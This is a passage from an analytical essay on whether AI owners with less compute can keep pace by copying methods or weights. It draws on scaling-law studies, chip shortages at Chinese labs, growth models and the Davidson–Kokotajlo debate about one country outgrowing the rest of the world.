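An experiment in mathematics gives some idea of how much more running time helps. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and in August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them, chose 68 that he thought both important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version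 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's full run cost roughly $20,000.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with more money for each. Across all attempts it solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
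|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |

Suppose two owners had identical copies of Astra, and one could spend $20,000 on these problems and the other $220,000. Based on these results, the richer owner would solve five problems and the other would solve two. Each of the three additional problems would cost about $67,000, compared with $10,000 for each of the first two. The extra money wouldn't help on problems 74 and 126, because Astra solved them every time for less than $300.

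The comparison is rough. Epoch AI does not count the additional attempts toward Astra's score, because it also varied the software around the model and tried some problems more often than others. These results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from larger budgets and how much from repeated tries or better software. Writing a proof in Lean also adds to the cost, sometimes by a lot. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems in an 18-page proof, and the Lean version that followed ran to 1.2 million lines.

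Astra made two to five attempts at most of the problems it failed to solve, but some of those problems were solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29 people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including the five that Astra solved for Epoch AI. Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The solutions from elsewhere don't show whether Astra would have solved more with a larger budget.

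### Laboratories short of chips

Developers with good models of their own have run out of machines to serve their customers. In January 2026, Z.ai limited new subscriptions to its coding service to 20 percent of their existing level, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. In February it released the weights of GLM-5 for anyone to download. Within hours so many people were using the company's own service that it had to find more machines. Even then it didn't have enough chips to run the model for everyone who wanted to pay, and customers met queues and delays. Z.ai then advertised for outside partners with computing power, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

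DeepSeek had the same trouble when it launched V4 in April. It said the Pro version would cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller Flash version because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek also expected V4's capacity to be limited until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship new machines in quantity.

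Companies may blame a chip shortage for other reasons, such as to excuse a high price. DeepSeek made a 75 percent cut in V4-Pro's price permanent in May, before the date it had given for the new Huawei machines, so the original price can't have reflected the shortage alone. In August DeepSeek (2026) began charging half as much at quiet times of day as at busy ones. Sellers often do this when they can't store what they sell, as with an hour of a chip's time.

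Z.ai's accounts are better evidence because they include volumes and prices. Z.ai reported in August that its customers' token use had risen more than 40-fold since the start of the year, while its average price had roughly doubled. Together, these increases suggest that demand was growing faster than the company could supply it. Z.ai referred to "persistent global supply constraints on compute" and said its research aimed for the most intelligent model possible "under current data and compute constraints". By then it was running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

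The richest laboratories also ran short of compute. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited customers' usage, although Anthropic alone had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax together. A laboratory can turn customers away because it has fewer chips than its rivals, or because it has too many customers for even a very large number of chips to serve.

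## Whether a method is worth less to an owner with less compute

Some training methods save a larger fraction of the compute in a big training run than in a small one, so an owner with more chips gets more from the same published idea. This differs from most of the earlier examples, in which a better method was assumed to help every owner in the same proportion.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare training methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 10²³, the gain is ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) allows the gain to vary with the size of the training run. The gain is then a function f(C), such that a model trained with the new method on C/f(C)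 FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on C FLOP.

If f(C) is the same for every C, the method is *scale-invariant*, and everyone who copies it multiplies their *effective compute* by the same number. Effective compute is the compute they would have needed to do as well with the old method. The ratio of effective compute between an owner with more compute and one with less therefore does not change. If f(C) rises with C, the owner with more compute gets a larger multiplier.

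Suppose, for example, that the gain is proportional to C^0.2, where C now stands for the compute an owner actually spends when using the new method. An owner with 100 times as much compute then has a gain 100^0.2, or about 2.5, times as large. If the poorer owner's gain is 4, the richer owner's is 10:

| | Compute | Gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer owner | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Richer owner | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

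The method widens a 100-fold gap in compute to a 250-fold gap in effective compute, even though both owners use it and neither has bought more chips. The owner with less compute should still copy the method, because doing so quadruples the effective compute it gets from its chips. But another method could have a gain below 1 in small runs and above 1 in large ones. An owner limited to small runs would do worse by adopting that method, so the strong version of the argument, that the copy is worthless without enough compute, would hold for it.

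### What small language models show about past methods

In an earlier study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same *loss*, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

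Most of the improvements were small. Rotary encoding, which tells the model where each word stands in the text, gave a 1.44-fold gain over the original encoding. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17-fold. The largest single gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the model rescales its internal numbers. The gains also overlapped. If four changes to the Transformer had each multiplied the others' gains, together they would have given 3.55-fold, but they gave only 1.33-fold.

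All the changes the researchers tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, including the switch to the Transformer from the *LSTM*, the leading design for language models before 2017. Published estimates for changes they couldn't easily test, such as better training data, added less than another factor of ten. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see whether the gain changed with scale. To reach an easy loss target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. The curves they fitted to the results were

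- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The comparison depends on the exponent, which sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage keeps widening. When the team removed the Transformer's later improvements, the exponent hardly changed (0.089 instead of 0.093), which suggests that those improvements are worth about the same to owners with any amount of compute.

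A second change whose value depends on scale was in how developers divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. A 2022 rule from DeepMind, called Chinchilla after a model trained with it, increases both by about 3.2 times. The rules give similar recommendations for small runs but diverge widely as runs get larger. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

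At that 2023 level, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the new spending rule 3.7-fold, and all the scale-invariant changes together 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, so the team compares them by their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of published progress might have been worth only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. They conclude that developers with large budgets benefited more from new algorithms than those with small budgets did.

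### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformers in the scaling experiments had only about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The 3,360-fold figure is for runs about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in the exponents would change it greatly. When the team changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total throughout that range.

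The team also points out that engineers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might improve faster with scale than they did here. The experiments cover inventions only up to 2023 and provide no direct evidence about the training methods behind newer reasoning models.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 commentary by the research organization Forethought, suggests that the study may understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Forethought cites two other studies, one of which found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain grew with compute in both studies, though their estimates of its size differ widely.

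Not every method favors the owner with more compute. Forethought also cites research suggesting that removing low-quality text from the training data helps in small runs but less as compute grows, until it is better to keep everything. A copied filter would therefore be worth more to the owner with less compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, may favor the owner with more compute, but the evidence is only suggestive. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, and small models seem to stop improving earlier than large ones. Nobody has measured the gain at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for loss.

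When a method works less well with less compute, the disadvantage is mainly for owners who copy the method rather than the trained weights. A copy of the weights keeps the full benefit the method had in the original run.

There is also some doubt about what it means for the gap to grow. A 100-fold gap in Transformer compute is still a 100-fold gap if one measures it in Transformer compute. It becomes a 600-fold gap only when one asks how much LSTM compute would do the same job, and nobody is going to use LSTMs. A fairer test is how well the two owners' models perform before and after both adopt the new design. If one owner has 10²² FLOP and the other 10²⁴, the fitted curves imply the following:

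| Design both owners use | Poorer owner's loss above the floor | Richer owner's loss above the floor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.53 |

These numbers depend on the same long extrapolation, but they show what copying could do. With the Transformer, the owner with less compute does better than the other owner would have done with an LSTM and 100 times as much compute. The Transformer widens the gap between the two owners when measured as the ratio of their losses, but narrows it when measured as the difference. People who disagree about whether small developers can catch up are often using different measures.

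### Wider access and better performance at the top

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93 percent accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such progress. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets better performance for the same money. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to methods that need less training data.

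Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with a particular useful ability. As methods and chips improve, the large developer gets the ability first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then, the large developer's models can do other things that the individual's cannot. Open-weight models show a similar pattern, trailing the best closed ones by some months, though their developers are far from poor.

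The lead disappears if performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute can't do noticeably better now. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may keep its customers even after it loses its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into software that people already use. An owner with less compute could therefore copy a model successfully and still fail to win over its rival's customers, because they don't want the trouble of switching.

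### The case that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that small developers could get close to the best models even when the richest developers keep spending more. Hans Gundlach is also the lead author of the work on LSTMs and Transformers, so the two results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

Their argument rests on diminishing returns. They use a standard formula for the loss of a well-trained model, 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), and compare two developers who start with $1,000 each, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. The small developer, whose models they call "meek", goes on spending $1,000 per model. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year. The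 large developer gets the same improvements and also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the difference between their losses is

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

Putting in some values of t gives:

| Years | Large developer's spending compared with the small one's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
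| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because both developers approach the floor and the large one, being nearer to it, has less left to gain. Nobody could follow the large developer's path for the full twenty years, because it would end with a single model that cost over $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. But spending does not have to grow that fast for the difference to shrink. If the large developer keeps 100 times as much compute as the small one, the difference shrinks from the start as both add compute.

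The timing of the peak depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about nine years. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents between these two values in their own Transformer experiments.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson looked for the same convergence in real models. They compared the best models overall with the best costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens. The gap between their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, had narrowed considerably. This helps anyone who rents a model or runs a copied one, but a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, though if anything the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

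The calculation also assumes that both developers get every algorithmic improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by some of the same people, concedes that secret methods could slow the small developer's progress substantially. It argues that the small developer would still eventually catch up on measures such as loss, as long as some progress is shared.

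Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that private and shared methods contributed about equally to reducing the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro. That compute fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included smaller ones. Suppose, then, that the small developer gets only the square root of each year's 2.8-fold improvement, or about 1.7-fold, and the large one gets all of it. After ten years, the difference in loss is 0.21, instead of 0.09 without secrecy. An imitator could close much of that extra gap by obtaining the private methods.

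The two studies measure different things, which may explain why the 8,000-fold saving seems at odds with the finding that algorithms have helped small developers little. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss in experiments that fixed the training data and kept compute very low. Those experiments would miss any improvement in test scores that a small developer gets from choosing better data or training on a larger model's outputs.

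### Why the choice of measure matters

The shrinking gap in loss is weak evidence about usefulness unless a small difference in loss also means a small difference in what a model can do. Fogelson and colleagues also consider other measures, and call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually shrinks to nothing even though one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, is meek if more compute never lowers the score, because both developers end up near the highest score they can reach.

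A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP raises log(log C) only as much as going from 10¹² to 10²⁴. Most unlimited measures that people care about grow faster than log(log C), so the richer developer keeps its lead or extends it.

A model can look weak beside a rival on one measure and not on another. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under the standard formula, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A model trained with 100 times the compute of a rival would therefore make about half as many errors. Suppose the poorer owner's model fails at 2 percent of the steps in a software repair and the richer owner's at 1 percent. If both later cut their errors tenfold, to 0.2 and 0.1 percent, the poorer owner's model still fails twice as often, but the difference in success per step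 falls from one percentage point to a tenth of a point.

If one failed step ruins a whole repair, the poorer owner's first model has an even chance of completing 34 steps in a row, and the richer owner's has an even chance of completing 69. After the improvement, the figures are 346 and 693. The richer owner can still take on repairs twice as long, but the difference has grown from 35 steps to nearly 350. The two models are now almost equally good for short repairs, but a customer with a 600-step repair would want the richer owner's.

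Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison with data from METR, an organization that measures AI models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. They assume that the length of task the best models complete half the time doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Starting both at GPT-4 in March 2023, their formulas give these results:

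| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks, best model | 96% | nearly 100% |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed-budget model | 69% | 97% |
| Task length at 50% success, best model | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Task length at 50% success, fixed-budget model | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |

They present this as an illustration, not a forecast. Even on the one-hour tasks, the gap grows to more than 25 points before it shrinks. An owner that loses its customers in the fifth year may go out of business before the gap nearly closes in the tenth.

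### Being good enough and being ahead

Both results hold in chess. A cheap phone can now beat any human player, so someone who wants a program to beat a grandmaster gains nothing from a supercomputer. But beating a program that runs on a supercomputer still takes a great deal of compute.

Experiments with Hex, the game the strategy-stealing argument comes from, support the same conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues cite work showing that a program's playing strength rises as a power of its training compute. Strength is defined so that a player with strength 10 wins 10 games in 11 against a player with strength 1. If strength grows with the square root of compute, an owner with 100 times as much compute as its rival wins 91 percent of their games. If both owners then increase their compute a thousandfold, the one with more still wins 91 percent, although either program would now beat almost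 any human. The advantage can fade in some games, because a program that plays close to perfectly has little room to improve.

In some markets, a competitor profits only if it is ahead of its rivals. Pilz and colleagues cite automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can take the whole profit, and lawsuits, where one side's argument has to defeat the other's. A government contract that goes to the best-scoring model is similar. If the scores have a ceiling, the owner with less compute may score almost as high as its rival and still lose every contract.

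For a human-centered owner who wants to help people, absolute capability usually matters more than relative capability. If a copied model diagnoses an illness correctly, the patient is no worse off because a rival has a better model. On such tasks, the access effect and diminishing returns both favor the imitator, and a method that gives the richer owner a larger gain does the poorer one no harm. But the share claim and the parity claim are about influence, and gaining influence often depends on outbidding, outselling or outfighting somebody else. In those contests, the richer owner's extra gain from a scale-dependent method can harm the poorer owner, even if both have excellent models.

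Many markets fall between these extremes. A business that needs its software repaired will choose by price and delivery time once both owners' models can do the repair reliably. The owner with more compute can still run more copies, and Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much more it would earn by using its extra compute to do more tasks instead of doing each task better.

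## Whether a gap in compute widens, holds or closes

An owner can spend what its copies earn on chips to run more copies. Premise (4), that a poorer owner cannot readily make up the difference in compute, therefore depends partly on how fast each owner grows. The earlier ten-year example assumed that owners who use the same method grow at the same percentage rate, whatever their size. If larger owners grow faster, the gap widens even when the smaller owner has copied everything, and if they grow more slowly, it closes.

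### A growth model with three outcomes

Suppose an owner holds Y chips and adds to them at the rate

dY/dt = kY^p,

where dY/dt is the number of chips it adds per year. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how growth depends on size. Dividing by Y gives the percentage growth rate, kY^(p − 1). When p = 1, owners of every size grow at the same percentage rate, so their shares hold. When p is above 1, the larger owner grows faster and pulls away. When p is below 1, the smaller owner grows faster and catches up.

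For example, let one owner start with 1,000 chips and another with 2,000. Each row below uses a value of k that starts the smaller owner at 10 percent growth a year:

| p | Smaller owner after 4.5 years | Larger owner after 4.5 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 2,690 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,820 | 20,000 | 11 to 1 |

With p = 2, each owner's compute follows a *hyperbolic* curve, Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is its starting amount and t is time in years. If Y is in thousands of chips, k is 0.1. After 4.5 years, the smaller owner has 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 thousand chips, and the larger has 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 thousand. Half a year later, the larger owner's denominator reaches zero and the formula gives it infinitely many chips. Real growth would have to slow before then, if only for lack of power or materials.

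When p = 0.5, catching up is very slow. After a century the ratio is still 1.14 to 1, and the difference in chips has grown from 1,000 to about 5,100.

For an AI business, p depends on how income per copy changes with the owner's size. An owner with twice as many chips as another can run twice as many copies of a model. If both earn the same per copy and spend the same fraction of their income on chips, p is 1. The larger owner might earn more per copy because it can afford to train a better model, which would push p above 1. It might also earn less per copy because it has already served the customers who pay best, which would push p below 1. Copying can lower p, because once the smaller owner has copied the better model, the larger one loses its advantage in quality but may still have to cut its prices to find enough work.

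### Davidson's argument about countries

Tom Davidson uses the hyperbolic curve in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

In recent history, countries' economies have grown at a fairly steady pace, doubling their output roughly every 30 years. Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, by which he means AI that can automate physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on making more labor, which would produce more output and pay for still more labor. The growth rate would keep rising, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to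 speed up growth much.

He illustrates the effect with two countries on the same accelerating path. If one economy is 50 percent larger and both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up, so once output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the smaller economy.

The calculation so far assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output. Davidson argues that when countries trade, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. Suppose one country has 40 percent of world output, three others have 20 percent each, and all follow the curve with p = 2. If the three do not trade, the large country's share rises to 54 percent by time t = 0.015/k (with output counted in percentage points of the starting total). If the three pool their economies into a bloc of 60 percent, the large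 country's share falls to 14 percent by the same time. To outgrow everyone else, a country therefore needs to have more than half of world output or belong to a bloc that does.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson considers it plausible that a lead in AI would raise that share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

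A country with more than half of world output might still depend on foreign suppliers, since no country can make advanced chips entirely by itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade could cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But the leader would keep its share of the total, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually.

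Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century by adopting methods others had already worked out. He thinks stopping this might be extremely hard. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, already made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. The leader's companies would also compete to sell abroad, so the government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer.

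The other things AI needs are also spread across the world. Most factories and workers are outside the US, and so are many raw materials. Davidson expects that American AI systems would, for example, tell workers in German factories how to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. He leaves open whether American companies would keep most of the profit or eventually buy the factories. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

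Romer's equation for output requires a complete list of rival inputs, so comparing owners by compute alone leaves some out. An owner with few chips might have plenty of factories or land, and it could bargain with these as long as the owner of the chips could not easily replace them.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the US and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

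### What copying changes in the model

In the example with p = 2, the larger owner pulls away because its technology improves with its own size and nobody else can use it. Growth can be written as dY/dt = AY, where Y is the number of chips an owner has and A, its technology, is the number it adds per year for each chip it has. If A is k times the owner's own holdings, Y follows the hyperbolic curve.

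Now suppose the smaller owner copies every improvement at once. Both owners then have the same A at any time t:

dY₁/dt = A(t)Y₁ and dY₂/dt = A(t)Y₂.

Each grows at the percentage rate A(t), so the ratio Y₁/Y₂ never changes, however fast A rises. Growth can accelerate while shares stay fixed.

In the example, copying leaves the smaller owner with 10,000 chips after 4.5 years instead of 1,820, while the larger owner still has 20,000. Copying prevents the self-reinforcing growth in the lead that raised the ratio from 2 to 11, but the ratio stays at its starting value of 2. Accelerating growth therefore does not by itself undermine the share claim, and it does not support the parity claim.

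The larger owner may gain from an exchange too. If A depends on the two owners' combined holdings, because each uses the other's discoveries, they have 20,000 and 10,000 chips after only three years. Without an exchange they would have 5,000 and 1,430, so the larger owner would have a quarter as many chips but 78 percent of the total instead of 67. A growth maximizer would therefore have to choose between more chips and a larger share. Davidson makes the same point about countries, arguing that blocking sales of technology would lower American output but raise America's share of future world output.

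The fixed ratio is a derivation from a simple model, and it depends on these assumptions:

- Copying is instant and complete.
- With a given technology, an owner who has twice the resources adds twice as much. Methods that work better in large training runs break this assumption.
- Both owners reinvest the same fraction of what they produce, although a human-centered owner may spend more on other things.

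### Copying that takes time

Suppose the smaller owner gets each improvement D years late, so that it grows at the rate A(t − D). Let G be the factor by which the leader's resources have grown over the most recent D years. The model then gives

ratio now = starting ratio × (G now ÷ G at the start).

A delay does not put the smaller owner proportionally further behind while growth is steady, because G stays the same. The ratio between the owners' resources rises when the leader's growth accelerates. For example, the delay might be six months and the starting ratio 2 to 1, with both owners growing at 10 percent a year. If the leader's resources start doubling every six months, the ratio rises to about 3.8 to 1. If they start doubling every month, it rises to about 120 to 1.

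If growth later falls back to 10 percent a year, the ratio returns to 2 to 1, because the smaller owner goes through the same boom six months later, provided the resources for it are still available. Forethought's essay describes how a leader could prevent the second boom by claiming new resources during its lead, especially solar energy in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

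In a comment on Davidson's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that leaks, spying and the study of rivals' products happen at a human pace. If AI systems made one country's technology advance at 100 times the normal speed, people elsewhere would still need about as long as before to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop, because no human employees would know the important secrets.

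Davidson replied that copying should speed up as well. Someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so AI that speeds up invention a hundredfold ought to speed up copying at least as much. The two were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo imagined superintelligent AI on one side and people on the other, while Davidson assumed the copiers would have powerful AI too, perhaps six months behind the leader's.

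Kokotajlo thought being six months behind would be nearly as bad. In *AI 2027*, when AI is speeding up the leader's research 100-fold, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that in such a scenario six months might mean a million-fold gap in effective compute. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast. Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI to copy American products.

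Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's compute, and the US with more than ten times as much, to show how far a lead could outweigh a shortage of compute. He conceded that with that much compute the US would probably catch up quickly, so he stipulated that it would need six more months to reach superintelligence, and he called the setup unlikely. In those months, he argued, Israel could sell software, drugs and other products to the whole world, buy materials with the proceeds, and build factories full of advanced robots while the US was still converting its first factories.

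By the formula above, a country with a six-month lead must grow tenfold in that time to overtake a rival with ten times its resources, which means doubling every 1.8 months. A country with 5 percent of the world's resources must grow 19-fold to overtake the rest of the world combined, which means doubling about every six weeks. A country that doubled every three months would only quadruple in six months.

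Davidson's main reply was that once the rapid gains in software ran out, the countries behind would reach AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, those countries would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo agreed that this would follow but expected the growth in software and industry to overlap. The leader could then have more than half of the productive capacity that matters for further growth before its rivals got equally good AI. Davidson agreed that this would be enough but doubted that anyone could know whether physical capital would so soon be doubling in under three months.

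Davidson also thought existing companies could slow the leader down. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait six months to deal with the second country to develop advanced AI. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson expected that getting suppliers to switch would take many months, and doubted that hacking would work because companies like ASML keep important data on machines without an internet connection. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that the leader might sabotage other AI projects and keep its monopoly for years. In the model, sabotage would lengthen the delay.

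The essay's calculation for a single company also depends on how fast the company's capital grows. The company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To pass that total before its lead ends, the company would have to double its capital every month. Forethought's essay puts the doubling time soon after AGI at about a year. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later added that the company would by then have much better AI than the first AGI, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

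Both men were guessing at these speeds, and Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* his "extremely unconfident best guess". Current evidence can inform only one part of the dispute, which is whether AI could improve its own software fast enough to make six months so valuable.

### Whether compute or ideas limit AI research

AI systems already help improve the algorithms behind their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate without more people or compute. They roughly estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, and that each increase in efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 raises capability by 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

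Suppose a one-point gain on the index makes research 15 percent more productive. Algorithms then become about 15 percent more efficient, which adds about one more point, and the process sustains itself. If a one-point gain raises productivity by less than 15 percent, each round of gains is smaller than the last.

To estimate the effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. By this arithmetic, each round of feedback is a little over half as large as the one before. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in research productivity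 over the same 16 points.

The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average over a period when the effect was probably growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold. Experiments with small language models also contradict the calculation's assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

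How the feedback develops depends on what limits AI research. Laboratories use most of their research compute for experiments, so a larger staff of AI researchers might just wait longer to test its ideas. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

A test by METR suggests that ideas can run out too. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR put the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and much of that work went into ideas that failed. Six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 then tried to improve a highly optimized version, but made only small contributions. Cunningham and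 colleagues report that the models found some improvements cheaply, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The test covered only one task, and the human contestants had already found many of the easy improvements.

The distinction between compute and ideas becomes less clear as AI does more of the thinking. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An owner with 100 times as much compute as its rival can run 100 times as many AI researchers as well as 100 times as many experiments. If returns diminish as quickly as they did in the speedrun, most of those researchers add little, and the rival isn't far behind in discovering methods. If research is held back by a lack of large experiments, the owner with more compute discovers more, and its rival depends more heavily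 on copying.

A shortage of compute for experiments would be especially bad for Kokotajlo's imagined Israel, because its lead comes from software and it has less than a tenth as many machines as its rival to extend that lead.

AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that two necessary processes each take half the compute in a training run, and that AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them. The run then needs about half as much compute, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A leader that kept this improvement secret would have at most a twofold advantage in training until someone improved the other process.

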